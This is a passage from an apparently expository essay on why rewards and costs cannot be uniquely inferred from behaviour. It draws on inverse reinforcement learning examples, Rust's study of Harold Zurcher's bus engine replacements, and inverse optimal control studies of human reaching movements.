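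### Why noisy behaviour can reveal more

Replace the two step features with an energy cost, so that the agent's reward is w_P × position − w_E for each step in either direction. Suppose the agent is optimal and walks to the far end. From position 1, staying put is worth 10w_P, while going to the end is worth 19w_P − w_E, so the observer can conclude that w_E is at most 9w_P. Watching the agent at position 0 gives her the same inequality, so she can't tell whether the agent gives energy no weight or quite a large one.

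Ng and Russell also use inequalities to characterise the rewards that make a policy optimal. For a reward that depends only on the state, the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the chosen action as under any other. Cao and colleagues add that an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice doesn't vary smoothly with the reward. Small differences in the weights therefore usually don't change the agent's behaviour.

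A maximum causal entropy agent occasionally steps the wrong way, and the frequency of these steps is informative. With α = 1, the log-odds of stepping right rather than staying at position 0 are

−w_E + 0.9[V(1) − V(0)]

and the log-odds of stepping left rather than staying at position 1 are

−w_E − 0.9[V(1) − V(0)]

The unknown values cancel in the sum, leaving −2w_E. If the log-odds are 1.2 and −2.2, the energy weight is 0.5. The agent ends the round trip where it started, so only the energy can explain its reluctance to move. The observer can then work out the position weight from how often the agent stays at each position. She can also check her model, because the same sum for positions 1 and 2 should again be −1. An optimal agent never steps left, so she can't get the second log-odds from its behaviour.

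Boltzmann agents reveal about as much. Their compatible rewards follow the same formula, except that 1/β takes the place of α and log π(a | s) is measured from the log probability of the most likely action in that state:

r(s, a) = (1/β) [ log π(a | s) − max over a′ of log π(a′ | s) ] + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

In the corridor, the sum of the two log-odds gives the same energy weight under both models if α = 1/β. The position weight will generally differ, because only the maximum causal entropy agent gets a bonus for randomness, and it has three options in the middle of the corridor but two at the ends. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models would therefore generally misjudge how much the agent values being in the middle.

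Noise helps the observer only up to a point. In the example, the agent at position 1 steps left about once for every nine times it stays, which is often enough to measure. The observer would wait a very long time for a much more precise agent to make a mistake, and she would learn nothing about the weights of an agent that chose completely at random. The mistakes are useful only because the model relates their frequency to how much reward they lose. If some of the steps left were lapses like the robot's, the calculated energy weight would be wrong.

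### Other discount factors and other environments

The settler and the walker can be told apart by their behaviour if their discount factor γ changes from 0.9 to 0.5. Going to the end from position 0 is then worth 1.5 to the settler and 13.5 to the walker, so a noisy walker would set off much more reliably. The combination of features that has no effect becomes 0.5 × right − 0.5 × left − 0.5 × position, so the compatible weights lie along a line with a different direction from the one at γ = 0.9. An observer who sees the agent's policy under both discount factors can find the single point where the two lines cross.

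Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the observer knows the policies of two maximum causal entropy agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or environments. Subtracting one agent's reward formula from the other's removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. There is one equation for each state-action pair, but only two unknowns for each state. If the two problems differ enough for these equations to determine at least one value function up to a constant, the reward is also identifiable up to a constant.

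Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted rewards to one policy with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost exactly but didn't match the true reward. When they added a second policy with γ = 0.25, the fits recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They had the exact policies and transition probabilities in both cases. With estimated policies, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the policies don't become large errors in the reward. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 would be a poor choice for the same reason as the robot's two nearly parallel menus.

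I doubt many observers will find two agents with identical rewards and different, known discount factors. Different environments are easier to find, but they must differ in what the actions do. Suppose a trapdoor in the corridor drops the agent back to position 0 when it steps right from position 1. An optimal settler would stand at position 1, while an optimal walker would keep stepping right and falling through.

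Additional experts who share the reward but face different transitions or have a different discount factor can help in the same way, because each adds an equation for every state and action but only one new unknown for every state. With linear features, identifying the reward again depends on whether a matrix has full rank. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, credit Rolland and colleagues (2022), among others, with noticing a rank condition of this kind.

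### Choosing a reward by convention

An analyst with only one policy can narrow the set of rewards that explain it by making assumptions. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, usually zero. Kang calls this an anchor action. The assumption fixes v, and therefore the whole reward. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions connect the states in the right way, as they do in the corridor.

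The two conventions give opposite answers about the corridor. The answer is the walker if staying is the anchor action, worth zero everywhere, and the settler if the reward can depend only on the state. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is fair as long as the corridor stays the same, but the normalisation becomes a substantive claim about the agent when the reward is used to predict what the agent would do if the corridor had a trapdoor.

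*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another convention, choosing one compatible reward by least squares and proving how fast its estimate converges. This guarantee applies to the chosen reward, which may not be the agent's.

### Deadlines and loops

Shaping can change the agent's behaviour when the agent faces a deadline. After T steps, the telescoping sum still contains γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent finishes. With two steps in the corridor, the progress feature adds 0.81 for each unit of final position, so its weight now affects what the agent does.

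In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when a deadline is enough to identify the reward. They study maximum entropy agents in deterministic environments. From a given start, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can calculate the difference in total reward between any two trajectories. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Under strong identifiability, the observer can also recover the reward of each state and action, up to a constant.

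Recovering individual rewards from totals requires solving a system of linear equations, and the trajectories must be varied enough to determine the solution. For example, if an agent has to alternate between two rooms, adding c to every reward in one room and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other doesn't change its behaviour. The changes cancel over each round trip, and any remainder at the deadline depends only on the starting room. They would no longer cancel if the agent could stay in a room for an extra step.

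Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose points are pairs of a state and an action, with arrows to the pairs that can come next. If every point can be reached from every other, the reward is strongly identifiable for a long enough deadline exactly when the graph is aperiodic. A graph is aperiodic when no number above 1 divides the lengths of all its loops, and one point with an arrow back to itself is enough to make it so. They apply this to a neuroscientist who studies a mouse in a maze with cheese, scents and traps, and advise her to give the mouse the option of staying in place.

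These results depend on several assumptions. Cao and colleagues, who extend them to uncertain outcomes, assume that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows the reward for the final state. If the reward could vary freely from step to step, v could too, and the original ambiguity would return. The observer also has to watch many runs, because the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches.

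An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how much it values outcomes it can't influence, whatever its deadline. Kim and colleagues describe an environment that moves to a random state regardless of what the agent does. One state is worth 10 more than the rest, but the agent behaves just as it would if all states were worth the same.

### Opponents who change their strategy

In a game, each player is part of the others' environment, so an observer who also plays can change the environment of the agent she observes. Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds by the Boltzmann rule. The follower's log-odds depend on the features averaged over the leader's strategy. If the follower has m actions, one leader strategy gives m − 1 equations, which can identify at most m − 1 weights.

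Their running example is a ranger who wants to learn what drives a poacher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poacher chooses between a northern area and a southern one with three fewer animals. He weighs the animals against the risk of meeting the ranger, with precision 1. If she divides her patrols evenly, the risk is the same in both areas, and she can infer from log-odds of 1.2 for the north that each animal is worth 0.4 to him. She learns nothing about how much he fears her, which she needs to know to plan her patrols. If she then spends 80% of her time in the north and 20% in the south, the risk is 0.6 higher in the north. Log-odds of 0.3 for the north would then mean that he puts a weight of 1.5 on avoiding her.

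Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who learns about the follower by playing one fixed strategy can't be sure of keeping her loss below a certain level when she plans with the inferred reward. This holds for every fixed strategy, even with unlimited data. They therefore propose an algorithm that varies the leader's strategy. With d weights and K rounds, its loss shrinks in proportion to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, and they show that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on K in the hardest games.

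### What to do with the rewards that remain

The telescoping argument implies Skalse and Abate's finding that the ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, at least for the two noisy models. Any two compatible rewards differ by a shaping term, which changes the return of every plan from a given start by the same amount, so a plan that is best under one is also best under the other. For an optimal agent, the argument also requires that the agent sometimes takes each action that ties for best. Otherwise a constant reward could count as compatible, and every plan is optimal under a constant reward.

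A new environment can break this equivalence, because the shaping term contains an average over the next state. Suppose two rewards differ by u(s) − γE_old[u(s′)], where E_old is the average under the old transitions. In the new environment, the difference is a proper shaping term plus a remainder:

γ ( E_new[u(s′)] − E_old[u(s′)] )

The observer never learnt u, so the remainder can be large and of either sign. It is zero for every u only if the transitions haven't changed. The Lucas critique of 1976, which Cao and colleagues cite, is a related warning from economics that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a pattern that fitted the old behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

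Suppose the observer has to program a replacement for the agent in the corridor with the trapdoor, starting from position 0. She knows that the original agent was either the settler or the walker, and is considering two plans:

| Plan | Return if the agent was the settler | Return if the agent was the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Go to position 1 and stay | 9 | 9 |
| Keep stepping right | 4.7 | 90 |

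Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods would in effect pick a compatible reward arbitrarily and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli propose instead choosing the plan whose worst loss over all the compatible rewards is smallest. Compared with the best plan, the observer could lose 81 by staying at position 1 but at most 4.3 by stepping right, so she should step right. The worst loss also measures how much the missing information matters for this decision.

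The answer depends on which rewards she allows. The settler and the walker are two points on a line of compatible weights that extends forever in both directions, so using the trapdoor can be arbitrarily valuable or arbitrarily harmful. If she allows the whole line, no plan has a finite worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting every reward to values between 0 and 1, and anyone who uses their approach to recover weights needs a similar limit and a reason for it.

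Their approach can also select a reward instead of a plan, choosing the one whose greatest distance from any compatible reward is smallest. This reward may itself be incompatible with the behaviour, just as the centre of a ring is not part of the ring. Its weights should not be read as a description of the agent, because it is chosen to limit the worst-case distance.

An observer with a prior over the rewards could minimise the average loss instead of the worst one. However, every observation in the original corridor has the same probability under the settler as under the walker, so watching the agent there never changes their relative odds. If she starts by thinking the settler nine times as likely as the walker, she will still think so after a million steps. She would learn far more by watching the agent at position 1 with the trapdoor open.

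## A bus fleet manager: running costs, replacement costs and patience

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and every month he decided which buses should get a new engine. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used those decisions to infer how Zurcher weighed the rising cost of running an old engine against the cost of replacing it. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, calls the model a founding application of empirical dynamic programming, and teachers still use it because it is simple. Before he could estimate any costs, Rust had to assume how patient Zurcher was.

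### The records and the model

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses, which provided 8,156 monthly decisions but only 60 replacements. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted a little over 200,000 miles on average, but some lasted about 80,000 and others nearly 390,000.

That spread ruled out Rust's first model, in which Zurcher looked only at mileage. If he had, his best policy would have been to replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust objected to adding a random error to this rule because the model would then describe a manager who optimises and also departs from the optimum at random. He assumed instead that Zurcher knew things the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running well, or a shortage of free service bays.

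The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Zurcher has two actions, with these payoffs for the month:

keep: −c(x) + ε₀
replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

Here c(x) is the monthly running cost, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, and RC is the replacement cost. The ε terms are the private Gumbel shocks of dynamic discrete choice. Only differences in running cost affect the decision, so Rust set c(0) to zero. He also fixed the scale of the shocks, which serves the same purpose as fixing the robot's precision. In his main model the running cost is linear, c(x) = 0.001θx, which leaves two weights to estimate, RC and θ.

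If p(x) is the probability that Zurcher replaces an engine in bin x, then

log[ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] = c(x) − RC + γG(x)

G(x) is the future gain from replacing, meaning how much more the bus will be worth to Zurcher next month if he replaces its engine now. A myopic manager (γ = 0) ignores this gain and compares only this month's running cost with the cost of a replacement.

### Estimating the two costs

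Rust first estimated how far buses travel in a month. A bus stayed in its mileage bin with probability of about 0.35, moved up one bin with probability 0.64 and moved up two with probability 0.01. Next he guessed RC and θ, solved Zurcher's decision problem for that guess, and calculated the probability of every recorded decision. An outer search kept adjusting the guess to make those decisions more probable. This method is called the nested fixed point algorithm because each step of the search involves solving the whole decision problem. Each step took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Finally, Rust re-estimated all the parameters together.

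He did this for a patient manager and for a myopic one (standard errors in brackets):

| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RC, buses from 1979 to 1983 | 11.73 (2.60) | 8.30 (1.04) |
| θ, buses from 1979 to 1983 | 4.83 (1.79) | 109.90 (26.16) |
| RC, buses from 1975 | 10.08 (1.58) | 7.64 (0.72) |
| θ, buses from 1975 | 2.29 (0.64) | 71.51 (13.78) |

Zurcher's cost records supplied the missing scale. A replacement cost $9,499 on average for the newer buses, so one unit in the patient model is worth about $810. At that rate, the newer buses' monthly running cost rises by just under $4 for every 5,000 miles (Rust gives $3.75), compared with $1.70 for the 1975 buses. This would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

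### Why Rust fixed the discount factor

Rust could not estimate the monthly discount factor, γ, precisely. A higher replacement cost and a lower discount factor both make a manager put off replacing engines. Changing γ from 0.9999 to 0.98 (an interest rate of about 27% a year) or 0.999999 (almost no interest) made almost no difference to the fit or to the other estimates. When Rust tried to estimate γ along with the costs, the information matrix was nearly singular, as it was for the robot with two nearly parallel menus. He therefore chose γ in advance.

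The problem gets worse if the running cost can take any shape. In a hypothetical garage, engines are new, worn or old. Each month, a new engine becomes worn with probability 0.1, and a worn one becomes old with the same probability. The manager replaces 0.1% of new engines, 1% of worn ones and 5% of old ones each month. One unit of payoff is worth $1,000.

Replacing a new engine brings no future gain, so the log-odds of −6.91 show that a replacement costs $6,910, whatever γ is. The replacement rates also reveal the future gain for the other engines. Replacing costs the same and leads to the same new engine whatever the bus has now, so the manager is more likely to do it only if keeping the present engine is worse. With Gumbel shocks, the difference in value between a new engine and an old one is log(0.05/0.001) = 3.91, and between a worn engine and an old one it is log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61.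 A replacement made this month will still be new next month with probability 0.9, so

G(old) = 0.9 × 3.91 + 0.1 × 1.61 = 3.68

The same method gives G(worn) = 2.23. The log-odds equation then gives the running costs:

c(old) = 3.96 − 3.68γ
c(worn) = 2.31 − 2.23γ

A myopic manager must therefore believe that an old engine costs $3,960 a month more to run than a new one, and a worn engine $2,310 more. For a manager with γ = 0.9999, the extra costs are $280 and $80. Both replace engines at exactly the same rates, as does a manager with any discount factor in between and the matching costs, so more years of records from this garage would not tell them apart.

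### What Zurcher's decisions say about his patience

Rust nevertheless rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher was myopic. With a linear running cost and all 104 buses, the patient model fits better by 6.4 units of log-likelihood, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. Ferrall found that Rust's code had put some buses in the wrong mileage bin after a replacement. Correcting the error changed the p-value only to 0.0003, so he concludes that the rejection stands.

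The rejection depends on the straight line, however. Rust also fitted both models with other cost functions:

| Running cost as a function of mileage | Log-likelihood, γ = 0.9999 | Log-likelihood, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function | −261.6 | −261.6 |

The patient model's advantage disappears as the cost function becomes more flexible, and with a cubic cost function the myopic model fits very slightly better. Rust's specification tests rejected neither the linear nor the cubic form. He acknowledges in a footnote that γ cannot be identified without prior knowledge of the payoffs.

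In the same footnote he gives a more convincing reason than the test to think that Zurcher was patient. If γ were 0, running costs would have to rise implausibly fast. For the newer buses, the myopic estimates imply an increase of about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 200,000 miles on its engine would cost about $5,000 a month more to run than one with a new engine, which is over half the cost of a replacement. The patient estimates put the difference at about $156 a month.

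This argument relies on knowledge about buses, not on Zurcher's decisions. Rust had no data on actual operating costs. He could probably have learned more about Zurcher's patience from a ledger of fuel and repair bills than from another ten years of replacement records, although the ledger would not have shown the cost of lost goodwill.

### The normalisation

Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that, in models of this kind, choice probabilities don't determine the payoffs even if the analyst knows the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks and the transition probabilities. As in the corridor, one number remains free for each state. If she fixes the payoff of one action in every state, the anchor action of the previous section, she can calculate all the other payoffs exactly. She needs to know the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks beforehand because, without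 further restrictions, she can't learn them along with the payoffs.

Rust's anchor is the assumption that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage. That would be wrong if a garage got less for an engine with more wear. Suppose that in the invented garage, an engine's trade-in value falls by $1,000 when it becomes worn and by another $1,000 when it becomes old. With γ = 0.9999, the same replacement rates now imply that an old engine costs $380 a month more to run than a new one, instead of $280. A manager who keeps a new or worn engine for another month has a one in ten chance of losing $1,000 in trade-in value, but an old engine's trade-in value can't fall any further. This makes keeping an old engine relatively more attractive than before, so its running cost must be higher to explain the same replacement rates.

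Rawat and Rust (2026) call the choice of anchor "far from innocuous" in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the two literatures. If the anchor is wrong, the estimated payoffs are wrong even when the model fits the choices perfectly.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader who gives up on a story pays nothing and gets nothing more from it, so setting the payoff of quitting to zero is reasonable. A payoff of zero for keeping a bus engine is harder to justify, because the engine's running cost is what the analyst wants to know.

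### Variables that change only the future

An analyst can learn how patient an agent is from a variable that affects future payoffs but not present ones. The assumption that the variable does not affect present payoffs is called an exclusion restriction. A myopic agent would ignore such a variable, so any response to it is evidence of patience.

Suppose some of the garage's buses run on a hard route, where engines wear twice as fast, but an engine in a given condition costs the same to run this month on either route. A manager with γ = 0.9999 and the earlier costs ($80 and $280, with no change in trade-in value) would replace only 1.0% of old engines a month on the hard route, because a new engine would soon wear out there. The log-odds of replacement are −2.94 on the normal route and −4.56 on the hard one, a difference of 1.62. The analyst can use each route's replacement rates to calculate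 the future gain, which is 3.68 on the normal route and 2.06 on the hard one, also a difference of 1.62. RC and c(old) are the same on both routes, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one route's log-odds from the other's, and γ must be about 1. If the manager had replaced 5% of old engines a month on both routes, γ would be 0.

This calculation is simple because a replacement wipes out the engine's history. In other problems, an action can affect payoffs for many months, and the equation for γ then contains γ², γ³ and so on. Suppose the variable makes an action worth 1 more next month and 1 less the month after, whatever the agent does in between. It should change the log-odds of that action by γ − γ². If the analyst observes a change of 0.24, γ could be 0.4 or 0.6.

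Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020) as showing that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor, provided the agent's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Abbring and Daljord prove only that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value, so their result is weaker than the intuition suggests. The restriction can also be inconsistent with the choices. In the example, γ − γ² is never above 0.25, so a change of 0.3 would mean that some part of the model is wrong.

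The analyst still has to defend the restriction. If old engines also burnt more fuel on the hard route, the manager would replace more of them there and the analyst would underestimate his patience. Madison's buses would have posed another problem, because the company moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes, which Rust describes as a substitute for more frequent maintenance. A bus's route was therefore partly a maintenance decision, and buses on different routes may have differed in ways that affected their costs.

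### Which predictions survive

Three managers now explain the garage's replacement rates equally well. They disagree about some changes to the garage but not about others:

| Manager | Extra monthly running cost, worn and old | Old engines replaced per month now | If a replacement becomes $1,000 cheaper | If engines wear half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $2,310 and $3,960 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
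| Patient, constant trade-in value | $80 and $280 | 5% | 8.0% | 12.3% |
| Patient, falling trade-in value | $80 and $380 | 5% | 8.0% | 16.1% |

The two patient managers react identically to the price cut, because their payoffs differ only by a shaping term, and subtracting $1,000 from the cost of replacing doesn't change that term. So an analyst with the right discount factor and transition probabilities can predict the effect of a tax or subsidy of a known amount even if her anchor is wrong. She also needs to know the scale of the payoffs in dollars, which Rust got from Zurcher's cost records. Her predictions would also be correct if one of the actions were banned, because a ban doesn't change the shaping term either.

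If engines wear more slowly, the average over next month's states changes and the shaping term no longer cancels. The prediction then depends on which anchor she chose. A percentage change in running costs causes a similar problem, even if engines wear as before. A 10% cut saves $28 a month on an old engine if its extra running cost is $280, and $38 if it is $380. The two patient managers would respond differently to that cut, although they would agree about a $30 cut.

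An error in the discount factor is worse, because it makes the predicted response wrong even when the price cut is known. The patient managers respond less than the myopic one because they have less reason to hurry when replacements will still be cheap next month. Rust found the same pattern in Madison. His patient and myopic models predicted the same number of replacements at the actual engine price, but the myopic model predicted more at lower prices and fewer at higher ones.

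Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), among others, showing that some predictions are identified even when the payoffs are not. An analyst can therefore check whether the prediction she needs depends on the anchor before worrying about whether the anchor is true. This doesn't help if she wants the weights themselves, because she can't tell from the garage's replacement records whether the running cost of an old engine is $280 or $380.

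### Do the assumptions carry the answer?

Economists accept such assumptions because they often have to predict the effects of changes that have never happened. Engine prices in Madison had barely changed, so there was almost no price variation from which a regression could estimate the effect of price on replacements. Rawat and Rust give a larger example from Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used those estimates to simulate the effects of lower taxes. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions.

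Stating the assumptions also lets other people test them. Rust tested his assumption that, once mileage is taken into account, the private shocks are unrelated from month to month. He found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses, but it failed for the newer buses and for all the buses together. He suggests that lasting differences between individual buses may be responsible. If so, an analyst who treats a permanent feature of a bus as a fresh shock every month has a misspecified model and is estimating pseudo-true values of RC and θ.

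The objection is that the assumptions can affect the results more than the data do. The records contain very few engines with more than 300,000 miles. Quadratic and cubic running costs fit about equally well, but the estimated replacement rate falls after 350,000 miles with the quadratic and rises sharply after 300,000 with the cubic. Rust asked Zurcher which curve looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the linear and square-root versions, in which the monthly replacement rate levels off at 7% or 8%, and explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. The interview provided useful evidence, but an analyst observing a robot or an animal would need another source.

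The objection is right about Zurcher's patience, because the statistical test depends on the shape of the cost function. It does less damage to the study as a whole, because Rust reported the fits that show this dependence and gave a separate reason to believe that γ is large. His estimate of $3.75 is best read as conditional on patience, a straight-line cost and a constant trade-in value.

Machine learning methods that leave such assumptions unstated still need them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, suggests why the two fields differ on this. Identification is the defining challenge for econometricians because they mostly work with records of choices they didn't control, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have usually had a simulator that could generate as much data as they wanted. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page in the documentation of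 the econirl software package, reviews several popular IRL methods and finds that many fit behaviour well but fewer identify a reward that an analyst could use to predict behaviour under new conditions. IQ-Learn, for example, adds a penalty that selects one of the many compatible rewards.

The difference can show up when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A controller trained with GAIL, which imitates the expert's pattern of states and actions, failed completely. Adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the shaping term, produced a reward from which the robot could learn to crawl. But the proof that this method recovers the reward assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state. A bus garage meets neither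 condition, because mileage varies unpredictably from month to month and the reward depends on whether the manager pays to replace an engine.

Rawat and Rust expect each field to gain from the other's methods, and some recent work already combines them. Lee and colleagues used adversarial IRL with neural networks that process the text of each instalment, which would have been far too much computation for the nested fixed point algorithm on Rust's PC. They still had to assume that a reader who quits gets zero reward.

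## Human arm movements: which mixture of costs does the body minimise?

Researchers who study arm movements don't know which costs the nervous system takes into account, whereas Rust knew that a bus manager has to pay for repairs and new engines. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths, yet most people's movements look much alike. One common explanation is that the nervous system chooses the movement that minimises some cost. Inverse optimal control is the attempt to infer this cost from recorded movements. It resembles IRL, but with costs instead of rewards and in continuous time. Analysts usually assume that the agent moves optimally. Since real movements always deviate a little from any optimum, analysts look for the cost weights whose optimal movement is closest to the recorded one.

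### Reaching for a bar

Many of the proposed costs predict nearly the same path when people reach from one point to another. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, therefore asked people to touch a vertical bar at any height they chose. In simulations, two popular costs were easier to tell apart when the target was a bar rather than a point. The bar served the same purpose as the well-chosen second menu in the delivery robot example.

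Twenty people sat in front of a bar 2.5 metres tall. On each trial they looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, which gave 2,000 movements in all. Most people tended to touch a preferred part of the bar, which depended on the starting posture.

The study considered eight costs from earlier research:

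| Cost | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Energy | Work done by the joint torques, counting braking as well as pushing |
| Angle acceleration | Squared acceleration of the joint angles |
| Angle jerk | Squared rate of change of that acceleration |
| Hand jerk | The same for the hand's position in space |
| Geodesic | Length of the path through the joint angles, measured using kinetic energy |
| Torque | Squared joint torques |
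| Torque change | Squared rate of change of the torques |
| Effort | Neural input to the muscles |

The total cost is a weighted sum of the eight, with no negative weights. To find the weights, Berret and colleagues ran one search inside another, much as Rust did. The inner search took a set of weights and calculated the best movement of a simulated two-joint arm from each starting posture. The outer search compared these movements with the participant's average ones and adjusted the weights. The researchers fixed one weight at 1 to set the scale. They had to solve about 10,000 inner problems. Because the outer search can get stuck, they also restarted it from random weights, and the recovered mixtures were fairly stable.

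For the participant Berret and colleagues describe in detail, energy made up about 58% of the total cost and angle acceleration 28%. Torque, torque change and effort had weights of exactly zero. Averaged across all participants, energy contributed about 40% and joint smoothness (angle acceleration and angle jerk together) about 35%.

The method assigned no weight to energy for two participants who touched the bar at unusually variable heights. Their average fitting errors were 6.1 and 6.2 cm, among the largest in the study, and Berret and colleagues suggest that the method had detected people who were minimising something else. However, it assigned some weight to energy for the participant with the largest error, 6.5 cm. The method also fits average movements, and the average of very different movements may be one that the person never made.

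### A weight is not a contribution

The geodesic cost had a non-negligible weight for the same participant but generally contributed less than 1% of the total cost. A cost's contribution is its weight times its value for the chosen movement, divided by the total, so a cost with small values can have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Measuring path length in metres instead of centimetres makes its value 100 times smaller and its weight 100 times larger, but doesn't change its contribution.

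An invented example shows that weights and contributions can differ even when the units match. Suppose a person chooses only how high to touch the bar. The energy cost is the squared distance from 20 cm above the shoulder, and the smoothness cost is the squared distance from shoulder height. With a weight of w on energy and 1 − w on smoothness, the best height is 20w cm above the shoulder, so a person who touches the bar at 8 cm has an energy weight of 0.4.

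At that height, the energy cost is 12² = 144 and the smoothness cost is 8² = 64. After weighting, these become 57.6 and 38.4. Energy contributes 60% of the total despite its smaller weight, because the hand is further from the height that minimises the energy cost than from the height that minimises the smoothness cost.

Contributions can mislead too. If holding up the arm adds 96 to the energy cost at every height, energy's contribution rises to 71%, but the person still touches the bar at 8 cm. At the best height, a slightly higher touch would save as much weighted energy as it would lose in smoothness, whatever the two contributions are. So the 58% in the bar study doesn't mean that energy influenced the movement twice as much as angle acceleration.

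### Costs that predict similar movements

In the example, a 1 cm error in the measured height changes the energy weight by 0.05. If the smoothness cost were lowest at 18 cm instead of 0, the same error would change the weight by 0.5. The robot's nearly parallel menus caused the same sensitivity to error.

Adding a third cost that is lowest at 10 cm creates a worse problem. A person who touches the bar at 10 cm might care only about this third cost, or might give equal weight to the other two and none to the third. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case for strictly convex quadratic costs, in which each set of weights has one best movement but many sets of weights can share the same best movement.

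The bar study used the shape of the path as well as the height of the touch, and it covered five starting postures. Angle acceleration alone predicted the height to within about 5 cm, but for two postures it predicted a path that curved the wrong way. Energy alone missed the height by about 11 cm and predicted paths that were too curved. A mixture of the two, with the same weights for everybody, missed the height by about 8 cm but predicted the curves well. This is good evidence that the mixture describes the movements better than either cost alone. Angle acceleration and angle jerk were too similar to separate, so Berret and colleagues draw conclusions only about joint smoothness in general.

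They also found stretches of the bar where the cost was within 10% of its minimum, and suggested that people may be satisfied with any movement whose cost is low enough. In the invented example, a person with an energy weight of 0.4 who accepted anything within 10% of the minimum could touch the bar up to 3.1 cm above or below the best height. An analyst who assumed that one such touch was optimal could infer any weight from about 0.25 to 0.55.

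*Humans self-organise balance control strategies on a dynamic platform* reports that changing the weights on joint angles and velocities in a model of balance, while keeping the weights on torque fixed, had little effect on how the model recovered from a push. The paper suggests that people weight small deviations in angle and velocity equally, but a simpler reading is that recovery from small pushes reveals little about those weights.

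### The list of costs and the measure of error

None of the eight costs in the bar study depends on noise in the nervous system or on a detailed model of the muscles. Other researchers use different lists. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) simulate reaching with five costs that do not include absolute work. An analyst who fitted only those five to the bar data could not have found the energy cost.

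The 2022 paper on basis functions proposes checking the list of costs by measuring the distance between the recorded movement and the nearest movement that any mixture of them could produce. A large distance rules out the whole list. In the two-cost example, no mixture could come closer than 5 cm to a touch at 25 cm. A small distance is much weaker evidence for the list, because a touch at 8 cm fits any two such costs whose best heights are one below 8 cm and one above.

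Sometimes the failure is obvious. In *Walking paths during collaborative carriages do not follow the simple rules*, Maroger, Silva and colleagues (2022) took a method that had worked for people walking alone and adapted it to pairs carrying a table. They recorded 20 pairs on 1,080 trips. The method couldn't accurately reproduce the average or the individual paths, and even the same pair sometimes used different strategies to reach the same place.

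Other evidence can support a cost without any fitted weights. In very fast arm movements, opposing muscles are briefly inactive at the same time near peak speed. *The Inactivation Principle* (Berret, Darlot and colleagues, 2008) proves that a cost that varies smoothly with torque can't explain this if the movement is optimal. When a cost depends on squared torque, a very small torque adds almost nothing to it, so the optimal torque passes through zero without staying there. Absolute work, at a given speed, grows in proportion to torque even near zero, which can make it best to apply no torque for a while. The inactivity therefore supports a cost like absolute work, although it doesn't reveal the cost's weight.

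When no mixture fits perfectly, the recovered weights depend on how error is measured. Suppose the energy-only path in the two-cost example bulges by 5 cm, the smoothness-only path is straight, and the bulge of a mixture is proportional to its energy weight w. A person touches the bar at 6 cm with a bulge of 3 cm. An energy weight of 0.3 matches the height, but 0.6 matches the bulge. Least squares gives 0.32 if a centimetre of error counts the same in both, and 0.45 if a centimetre of bulge counts as much as four centimetres of height.

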